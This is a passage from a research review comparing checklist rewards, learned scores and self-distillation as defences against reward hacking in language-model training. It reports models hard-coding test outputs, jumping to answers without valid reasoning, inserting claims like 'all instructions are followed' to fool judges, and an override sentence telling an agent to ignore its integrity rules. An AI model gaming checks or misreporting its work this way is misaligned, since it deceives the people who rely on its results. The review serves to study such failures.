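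SDPO can also work when the environment returns only a score. It then uses a successful answer from the group as feedback for the failed ones. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% this way, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, with fewer loops and repeated calculations.

SDPO differs from GRPO in that its teacher has more information and each token has its own target. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, and the full version beat both. A single score therefore seems to lose information about both what went wrong and where.

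SDPO depends on how well the model can already use feedback. It was only slightly better than GRPO on small Qwen3 models and worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy also depended on what the feedback contained, reaching 39.9% with test output alone, 42.6% with a successful answer alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's own failed answer lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to repeat that answer.

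### Do the words matter?

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model write a second answer after it reads a critique. Their first method trains the model to give the corrected answer from the prompt alone. Their second method trains it with ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts and also trains it to predict the critique.

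The first method weights each corrected answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the *first* attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts succeeds and all four corrected answers do. Each corrected answer then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. GRPO normally subtracts the average reward of the corrected answers themselves, which would make every advantage zero here, and the model would learn nothing from the successful corrections.

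Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the model being trained, and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. The table shows results for a single attempt without feedback. The first four rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two give scores out of 10 from model judges.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Learning corrected answers | Predicting critiques |
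|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

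The policy in the column for GRPO with two attempts was given the same critiques during training. It learned to use them, but on most tasks its first attempts, made without a critique, barely improved. Binary Matrix is a clear exception. Feedback Descent, which uses critiques to improve text without changing the model's parameters, did well on LitBench, scoring 8.25, but hardly helped with the puzzles.

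In another experiment, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. The policy still made a second attempt, but learned less from it, so the gains came partly from the content of the critiques. Some of that content may have been the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems, which GRPO's correctness reward doesn't supply. The comparison therefore shows that critiques from a strong model are useful, but it is weaker evidence that a model would benefit from its own.

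### Feedback that follows the answer

A correct critique can still be a poor training signal. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on hard mathematics problems and varied only what the teacher received. It received either a reference solution or a critique that went through the student's answer step by step, copying the correct steps word for word and rewriting the wrong ones. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote these critiques with access to the reference solution. Kara and Ersoy also trained a third policy with GRPO, based on whether the final answer was right.

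| Training signal | Average accuracy | Problems where the majority answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect (GRPO) | 19.72% | 26.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% |
| Step-aligned critique | 35.83% | 56.67% |

The step-aligned critique beat GRPO by 16.11 points and the reference solution by 5.27. Differences between the teacher's and student's token probabilities may explain this. A reference solution may use different notation or take a different route, so a teacher given that solution assigns different probabilities from the student almost everywhere, even when the student's answer is entirely correct. With the step-aligned critique, the differences were concentrated around the mistake. Telling the teacher that a step was correct, without copying the step, again produced differences throughout.

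A bare checklist verdict such as "item 1: met, item 3: not met" doesn't identify any line of the code, and the word "met" may do little to protect the lines that were right. A judge that quotes the hard-coded line would give the teacher much more useful information.

However, the result rests on very little data: 282 training problems and 30 test problems, each test problem answered 12 times. The averages in the table correspond to 71, 110 and 129 correct answers out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also used the same 30 problems to pick the best checkpoint separately for each method and measure, which tends to inflate scores. The methods generated about the same number of answers, but this count leaves out the computation used by the 32-billion-parameter critic.

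### Giving the teacher a checklist

Open-ended questions may have a checklist even when they have no tests or reference solution. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) puts each prompt's checklist into the context of a teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, with an instruction to satisfy the checklist without mentioning it. The student sees only the prompt and writes one answer, and the teacher supplies the target probabilities for that answer. The objective resembles SDPO's, but it averages over tokens and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is more symmetrical than KL, with a cap on the size of its terms.

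The teacher receives the checklist but no record of which items the student's answer failed, so training needs no judge. In the leap-year example, the checklist would forbid special-casing, but the teacher would have to recognise the hard-coded line by itself.

The method depends on a model writing better answers when it can see the list. Qwen-2.5-7B met 33% of the weighted criteria on medical questions without the list and 78% with it. Across four models and two subjects, the gain was between 31 and 46 points. Training transferred only part of this gain to the student. Qwen-2.5-7B improved by 11.9 points on medical questions, about a quarter of its gain from seeing the list.

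Rezaei and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the training judge and GPT-5.4 to score the final answers. Averaged over the four models, self-distillation improved medical scores by 6.1 points and science scores by 4.9, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most results come from a single training run, and the researchers claim only that the methods are about equal. With a stronger judge, GRPO did better in some settings.

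Self-distillation's efficiency advantage over GRPO is clearer than the difference in quality. GRPO needed about 1.0 million judge calls for the medical prompts and 1.6 million for the science prompts, while self-distillation needed none. On Qwen-2.5-7B, self-distillation also reached its best score with answers about half as long as GRPO's. With reasoning models, training had to exclude the private reasoning, because the teacher's reasoning could refer to a list that the student would never see. Excluding it added 2 to 4 points.

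Someone still has to write a list for every prompt. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, train a model to do this in their method, Rubric-Conditioned Self-Distillation, which has two stages:

1. A student sees a question and writes a checklist for it. The teacher also sees a reference answer, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities along the student's own list. It thereby learns to write good lists without a reference answer.
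2. A second student answers the question. Its teacher sees the question and the list from the first stage, and the student again learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

Both stages use forward KL divergence, KL(teacher || student), which penalises the student for giving low probability to any continuation to which the teacher gives high probability. This is meant to preserve several valid ways of answering, since a list of criteria, unlike a reference solution, doesn't restrict the student to one.

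The table gives the average for Qwen3-8B over six benchmarks, most of them in science.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| GRPO | 69.2 |
| GRPO with checklist rewards | 69.6 |
| Self-distillation from a reference answer | 69.7 |
| Self-distillation from a checklist | 70.6 |

The most relevant comparison is between the two methods that use checklists, self-distillation and GRPO with an ordinary checklist reward. Self-distillation scored 1.0 point higher and did better on five of the six benchmarks. GRPO scored higher on RaR-Science, which grades answers against checklists, by 69.9 to 68.6. Self-distillation trained for 100 steps and GRPO for 500, so the evidence that self-distillation learns faster is stronger than the evidence that it produces a better final model.

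### Different uses for positive and negative items

RISED keeps the separate items but doesn't turn them into a reward. It trains one agent on household tasks, online shopping and database queries, where the environments supply the reward. A judge model labels each attempt with behaviours from a shared list of 59, which includes desirable behaviours, such as revising a plan after a failure, and undesirable ones, such as repeating a failed action.

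Wang and colleagues put positive items into the context of a self-distillation teacher, which can then provide a training signal even when all the attempts in a group got the same reward. They put negative items into the instructions for later attempts, to steer the agent away from its recurring mistakes. This division seems sensible, because a teacher given a description of good behaviour can show what to write next, while a warning is most useful before the agent acts.

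The labels also help to choose the training data. RISED generates twice as many groups as it needs and keeps those whose counts of behaviours resemble the whole batch without repeating what it has already selected. To test whether these counts are informative, the researchers trained a model only on shopping and measured its improvement in reward on three other environments. This improvement had a correlation of 0.60 with the similarity between the behaviours in the training and test attempts. The correlation was −0.52 with positive items alone and 0.04 with negative items alone. The useful information was in the combined pattern, although three environments are too few to say how general this is.

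RISED had the highest average pass rate with each model the researchers trained, and came first or second in every environment. Removing either the data selection or the self-distillation made it worse. RISED combines both of these with the warnings, so its overall lead can't be credited to self-distillation alone.

### A conflicting result

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is mainly about how to combine checklist verdicts, but it also tests self-distillation from a checklist as a baseline, following the design of Rezaei and colleagues. This baseline lowered the average score over seven benchmarks by 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.4 points for Qwen3-8B, while an ordinary checklist reward raised it by more than 6 points for both models.

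Differences in benchmarks can't fully explain the conflict, because both papers used HealthBench and ResearchQA, a set of questions from many research fields. The table shows how much self-distillation changed the scores.

| Source | Model | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | +6.6 | +8.6 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0 | +2.6 |
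| Rezaei and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Thinking | +2.6 | +3.2 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | −0.9 | −4.3 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | −4.3 | −8.7 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the smaller budget it gave self-distillation: one answer per prompt instead of eight, and at most 2,048 tokens per answer instead of 8,192. The number of answers is unlikely to be the reason, because Rezaei and colleagues also used one per prompt, with the same batch size and learning rate. The length limit may have mattered more. It probably cut off few medical answers, since the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's answers averaged about 3,000 characters, well under 2,048 tokens. But it could have interfered with longer texts, and the 8-billion-parameter model's largest loss, 12.8 points, was in creative writing.

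Turning off the model's reasoning doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation either, because Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct isn't a reasoning model and improved a lot. But it started lower than Qwen3-8B on HealthBench and may have had more to learn from a teacher of its own ability.

The choice of checkpoint could explain part of the difference. Rezaei and colleagues tested each run every 50 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best score on their own checklists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* evaluated its baseline after 350 to 700 steps, depending on the subject. If self-distillation helps at first and then does harm, one paper could report a gain and the other a loss from similar runs. Kara and Ersoy found that their models did best before the end of training.

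Li and colleagues suggest that progress might stop because showing the teacher the feedback makes less and less difference as the student learns the obvious corrections, and nothing in the standard method trains the teacher to find subtler faults. Their method therefore alternates between two updates. One trains the teacher, once it has read the feedback, to give successful answers a higher probability than failed ones, and the other trains the student to match the teacher. The method beat both GRPO and ordinary self-distillation on science and coding. But on hard mathematics, and with base models that had no instruction training, reinforcement learning on a plain correct-or-incorrect reward still worked best. Richer feedback seems to help least when the model can't yet make good use of it.

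### Faster learning and reward hacking

Nearly all these results show improved learning, with policies solving more problems, completing more tasks or meeting more criteria, often after less training. They aren't evidence of less reward hacking, which would require comparing proxy and reference scores. The coding experiment with SDPO allowed such a comparison, because the feedback came from only half of the tests. A policy that special-cased those tests would pass them and fail the others. But the main results report accuracy on all the tests, not the difference between the two halves.

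Self-distillation from a checklist uses no judge in training, so the policy can't learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. It can still learn the checklist's faults, since the teacher tries to satisfy whatever the list contains. The experiments by Rezaei and colleagues wouldn't reveal this, because all their benchmarks score answers against checklists.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the self-internalization gap closely tracked their panel's scores, so it could serve as a check on answer quality. Rezaei and colleagues' method also weakens this check, because it trains the policy to shrink a very similar gap between writing with and without the list. A small gap after training would show that the training had worked as designed, but it would no longer be independent evidence that the answers were good.

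Detailed feedback could even encourage hacking. Suppose a failed test reports that the function should have returned 29 for February 2024. A teacher that has read this might favour either the general leap-year rule or a line that returns 29 for 2024, since both would pass the test. Adding the verdict on item 3 would push the teacher towards the rule. Whether feedback makes a policy more honest or just better at passing tests depends on what the feedback contains as well as how much of it there is.

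### Written feedback when expert grading is scarce

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compares a training score with a more trusted one on tasks where only a few experts can judge the answers well. A weaker judge model receives an expert's written comments and then scores the policy's answers during training. As the policy changes, the expert comments on some of its new answers, and the judge learns from those comments too.

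Qwen3-8B wrote short stories in one experiment, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research in the other. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, and the weaker judge started as a copy of the policy. Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 graded answers, and used the resulting improvement as the 100% mark for the other methods.

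| How the judge used the expert's feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| As written grading guidance in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer graded answers | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Through fine-tuning on the full comments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

With more expert grading, fine-tuning the judge also reached 100% for stories, using a third as many graded answers as direct training. Updating the written guidance, which resembles a general checklist, brought little further improvement after the first round. For research plans, a judge with the guidance did no better than one without it. Fine-tuning the judge worked better than changing its instructions.

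The researchers also tested what the comments add to a score. They trained one judge on the expert's comments and scores, and another on the same amount of data with only the scores. When the policy trained against the second judge, it began to over-optimise within 200 steps, as the judge's scores kept rising while the expert's fell. Retraining the judge on fresh scores restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy soon exploited it again. The judge trained with comments was much harder to exploit. In a smaller experiment, a judge given only the comments did as well as one given both comments and scores.

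This is direct evidence that discarding written feedback can make a judge easier to exploit. But the judge trained on comments also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other gave a score immediately, so some of the robustness may come from that reasoning. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a language model's comments may be more consistent than a human expert's. The comments were also free-form, so the experiment doesn't test whether a list of separate verdicts would also make a judge harder to exploit.

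## What is the evidence that checklists reduce reward hacking?

To test whether checklists reduce reward hacking, researchers would train the same policy twice, once on a checklist reward and once on a single learned score, with the same prompts and the same amount of optimisation. At regular intervals, they would measure both policies' answers with a reference score that neither run had used. The closest experiments each leave out at least one of these conditions.

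Researchers need to track the reference score throughout training because the final score alone can hide reward hacking. Suppose one policy's reference score rises from 20 to 40 and then falls to 30, while another's rises steadily from 20 to 30. Both end at 30, but only the first got worse while it was still being rewarded. Likewise, RLCF's higher benchmark scores show that its checklists produced a better policy, but not that the policy hacked less.

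### How learned scores fail

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains for too long against a learned score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model's score and used the large model's score as the reference. The reference score rose at first and later fell, even though the small model's score was still rising.

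They measured how far the policy had moved by the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. If d is the square root of that divergence, the reference score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to its starting value when d = 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and delays it until d = 4.5. A checklist that reduced hacking should likewise give the curve a higher or later peak and a slower fall.

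Larger reward models had a lower β. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A checklist therefore needs to beat a well-trained reward model, since a poor one is easy to beat. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence from the original policy. Penalising this divergence, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping the training early.

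Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it for separate reward models also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, with GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. RLCF trains with DPO, one of these methods, so it could have the same weakness.

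Simple random error can't explain why the reference score fell. If the learned score were the reference score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the reference score, each extra point of learned score would raise the reference score by half a point on average, however far training went. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that other kinds of error must be involved.

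### Why errors at the top matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the errors that matter most are those among the highest-scoring answers. They rank the original policy's answers from 0 to 1 by the training reward, and again by true quality. If q(u) is the true quality of answers with reward rank u, the trained policy's expected quality is

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/τ) du / [τ(e^(1/τ) − 1)]

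The number τ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the original, so a smaller τ means more optimisation. The factor e^(u/τ) gives more weight to high-scoring answers. When τ is 0.1, the top tenth of answers gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

Suppose the reward ranks the worse half of answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half. The trained policy's win rate against the original then rises from 50% to about 63%. With further optimisation it falls back to 50%, because the answer the reward ranks highest is only of median quality. If the reward instead reverses the worse half and ranks the better half correctly, the win rate approaches 100%. In Zhang and colleagues' own calculations, ranking just the top 10% correctly brought the win rate close to the best possible at moderate levels of optimisation.

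The formula assumes that equally good answers always get the same reward, but real hacks break this assumption. For example, a hard-coded fix for the leap-year bug may get a high reward from the judge, while an equally bad answer that fails the tests gets a low one. The weighting still helps explain why such a hack is harmful, since its high reward gives it a large influence on training.

### Refining a checklist with excellent answers

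A checklist often can't separate the best answers because they all meet every item. Zhang and colleagues therefore refine each prompt's list in rounds:

1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial list from the prompt, with weights from 1 to 3.
2. A judge scores a pool of answers from strong models against the list.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the list to capture the differences between them.
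4. The process repeats with the revised list.

In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. Only one called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 added this to the checklist. With the revised checklist, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge the checklist items. They also trained it on scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned from GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of answers. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

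| Training reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 17.2% |
| Learned score, from the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Learned score, from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Learned score, from both | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Initial checklist | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Checklist refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Checklist refined with four such pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% |
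| Checklist refined with four pairs from 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The initial checklist had a lower win rate than any of the three learned scores, so splitting a standard into items wasn't enough. The most refined checklist beat all three, by at least 3.7 points on win rate and 4.7 on HealthBench. Refinement also helped in finance, where it raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6%.

When the researchers trained for longer on medicine and finance, policies using the initial list, or a list refined with only one pair, peaked early. Their win rates and benchmark scores then fell quickly, much as the reference score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With the lists refined using varied answers, performance stayed high for much longer but still declined late in training, so refinement delayed over-optimisation without preventing it.

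This is direct evidence that a better checklist is harder to over-optimise than a worse one. It doesn't show that checklists are harder to over-optimise than learned scores, because the longer runs included only checklists. The table compares checklists with learned scores, using the same policy, prompts and training method, but only at the end of a shorter run.

That comparison also favours the refined checklists. They drew on up to eight answers per prompt from leading models, while the learned scores used one or two pairs. GPT-4.1-mini, which applied the checklists, is closely related to the model that judged the win rates. HealthBench is a more independent reference, although it also grades answers against checklists. The reward model had only about 5,000 comparisons from each source, and Zhang and colleagues note that other developers have used up to 20 million.

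The explanation based on high-scoring answers also has only partial support. The researchers tested how often each list agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong answers, counting ties as errors. Agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial list to 49.2% after refinement with four pairs from Gemini, and to 47.9% after refinement with pairs from 16 models. Yet the 16-model lists produced the better policy, so agreement on strong answers can't be the whole reason.

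### Scoring the reasoning in mathematics

A model can hack a reward that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, even when the checker makes no errors. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2025) studies solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one example, a model must find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed attempts, it writes down the correct pair without deriving it, checks only the case n = 1, and declares the problem solved. The researchers call this unexplained jump to the answer a "miracle step".

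Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on final answers alone and had four annotators examine its unsound solutions. The most common fault was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. In miracle steps, which jump to the correct answer without a valid derivation, the model often seems to recall the answer instead of working it out. When the researchers made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely attempts for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other faults. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces this shortcut as strongly as a valid proof.

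The alternative, the Rubric Reward Model, scores the whole solution against a checklist written for that problem and penalises gaps in the logic. The table shows results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. A problem counts as "verified" only if at least one attempt has both sound reasoning and the right answer.

| Training reward | Right answer at least once | Verified |
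|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Checklist for the whole solution | 83.9% | 62.6% |

With the final-answer reward, more than half of the problems that the policy appeared to solve had no sound solution among the 1,024 attempts. With the checklist reward, the share was about a quarter, and miracle steps fell by 71%.

This is strong evidence that checklists can reduce one kind of hacking, because the final-answer reward failed to detect the unsound solutions. But the experiment compares a checklist with an answer check, not with a learned score. Unlike the answer check, the checklist reward is also based on the reasoning and relies on a stronger model's knowledge of the problems. A single overall score from a judge given the same reasoning might have worked as well. Yuan and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the checklist format from that of the stronger model.

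### Giving an agent a list of integrity principles

A checklist can also discourage hacking without any training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark with deliberately faulty tests. No correct program can pass these tests, so an agent that passes must have cheated, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. An honest agent submits a program that follows the specification, even though it will fail the tests.

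The researchers added nine principles to the agent's instructions. The principles forbid special-casing the tested inputs, require the agent to report impossible tests, and rule out excuses such as urgency. The agent also had to check its plan against the principles before writing code, cite the relevant ones, and repeat the check after every failed test.

The researchers compared this list with steering, which changes the model's internal activations as it generates text. They derived one steering direction from the difference between sentences in which the model decided to hack and sentences in which it declined. They found a second by searching for a direction that made honest statements more likely, and derived a third from sentences in which the model cited the principles.

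The agent, Qwen3.5-27B, attempted 30 impossible tasks twice each. It also attempted the original tasks, which have correct tests, as a check on whether an intervention harmed its ability to program. For each steering direction, the table shows the setting with the fewest hacks. If settings tied, it shows the one with the most solved tasks.

| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
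|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| List of principles | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Steering away from hacking | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Steering towards honest statements | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Steering towards citing the principles | 3% | 80% | 72% |

The list cut the number of hacked runs from 16 to 1 out of 60, with no sign that it made the agent worse at programming. Steering cut the number to zero, but a difference of one run is too small to show which method works better, especially as the researchers tried 20 steering settings and only one list. Steering towards honest statements did lead to more honest submissions than the list. With the list, 12 runs ended with neither a hack nor an honest submission, compared with 8 without any intervention.

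The experiment doesn't show which part of the instructions worked. The agent received the principles together with an instruction to analyse and cite them. The researchers didn't test either part alone or compare the combination with a single sentence forbidding cheating.

The effect was also fragile. In another experiment, the researchers added a sentence to the task, supposedly from its owner, telling the agent that its only goal was to pass the tests and that it should disregard any rule preventing this. The sentence undid most of the improvement, even though the principles already told the agent to treat such instructions as void. Meek and colleagues argue that steering would be more robust, but they didn't test this sentence on a steered model.

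The researchers didn't train the model, so the result doesn't show how a checklist would work as a reward. The model had no chance to learn, over thousands of attempts, that it could cite the principles and still hard-code the answers.

### Hacking rates in deployed models

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has published independent hacking rates for deployed models. It tested them as agents in 25 scenarios where they could get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates included:

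| Model | Developer | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Both companies publish detailed principles for their models, which may have contributed to the low hacking rates, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of a checklist. It compares finished models that also differ in size, training data, training tasks and much else, any of which could affect how often a model hacks.

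Moonshot's models also make that explanation less convincing. The company used written criteria as part of the reward for Kimi K2, yet iAfrica lists Moonshot's open-weight models among the worst for hacking. Moonshot may have trained its newer models differently, so this isn't good evidence against checklists either.

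## How do models exploit a checklist?

A policy can raise its checklist score without writing better answers if the judge credits items the answers don't meet (judge failure) or if the list omits something that matters (list failure). A better judge can fix only judge failures.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own checklist. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. Their panel of three leading models then graded the same answers.

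On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of items in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were giving credit wrongly. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all items and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

### Measuring judge failure

Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. They looked at the items that the training judge had newly credited, meaning that it credited them now but hadn't done so 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these items, by weight, that the panel rejects:

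exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

Here w is an item's weight. N is 1 if the training judge newly credits the item and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it and 0 otherwise. The sums cover every item for every prompt. If the judge newly credits three items with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the second, the rate is 3/10. An item that any panel model accepts adds nothing to the numerator, so the measure is conservative.

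| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A high rate doesn't prove that the policy has learned to exploit the judge. The judge's random mistakes are concentrated among new credits, which may be why the rate was already 39% at the first measurement. The rate can also rise because the policy has stopped making real progress, so fewer of the new credits are deserved.

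The scores are firmer evidence. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score also rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.6%. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

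The panel's advantage over the strong judge is less clear. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 medical items, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel's members scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been deserved. They also ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results vary with the random seed.

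### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited an item but the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge was wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three types of error.

The table uses made-up answers to illustrate all three with one item from their checklists. The item requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

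| Error | Share of cases | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting part of the item is enough | 36.0% | Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass. (Dilution is missing.) |
| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy. (The reader has to supply the reason.) |
| The right topic counts as the right claim | 29.4% | Blood volume rises in pregnancy. |

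The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type of error hardly differed between judges, between subjects or during training. The first type is surprising, because the judges had instructions to credit an item only if the answer met every part of it.

Each judge graded a prompt's whole list in one call, which may have added to the errors, because judges tend to be more lenient when they see many rules together. In the comparison with medical experts, grading the items one at a time changed agreement by less than 1.5 points, but those answers came from GPT-4 models that hadn't trained against the judge.

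The classification is also biased toward the panel. GPT-5.4, which sorted the disagreements into types, was on the panel itself and was asked why the training judge had been fooled. It had no way to report that the panel was wrong.

### Answers that certify themselves

A judge that accepts implied content may also accept a bare claim that the content is there. He, Li and colleagues (2025, *AdvancedIF*) saw this at Meta while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early on, the policy began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge rewarded them.

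In one example from He and colleagues, a user asks for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy follows most of the jokes with a note on which requirements they meet. It then declares the set suitable for the children, revises one joke and prints the whole set again several times. The notes are useless to a teacher but might help a judge who is checking the response against a list. The paper gives examples of this behaviour but no rates, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour was.

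In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted such answers. They showed a larger model the checklist for each science question and told it to write answers that maximised the score. They fine-tuned a smaller model on these answers, then trained it with GRPO on checklist rewards from Qwen3-32B. Although the smaller model never saw a checklist, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers after 600 steps of reinforcement learning.

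The task in one prompt was to write a derivation in statistical physics. The policy's answer contains a description of the derivation it is supposed to include, along with statements that it is at least 7,000 words long and "meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full marks. Another policy's answer to the same prompt, which included actual formulas, scored 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge model, Qwen3-32B, regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to credit claims of compliance and to quote the text that met each item. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could evidently detect many of the empty answers once it was told to look for them.

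Undeserved full marks also weaken the training signal. In 41.2% of the groups at step 600, the judge passed all eight answers on every item, so GRPO could not use the checklist scores to rank them.

The researchers suspect that the policy learned the habit from the larger model, whose answers may have mixed real content with claims of compliance. They tried a different first stage, in which the smaller model wrote its own answers and was trained to match the larger model's token probabilities on those answers. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of this policy's answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

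Changing the larger model's instructions was less successful. In another run, the researchers asked it for a complete answer and left out the instruction to maximise the score. The fine-tuned policy then learned to write outlines during reinforcement learning, and the judge still accepted a description of an answer in place of the answer. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, the policy told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. Regrading cut this policy's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

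### Planting a bias in the judge

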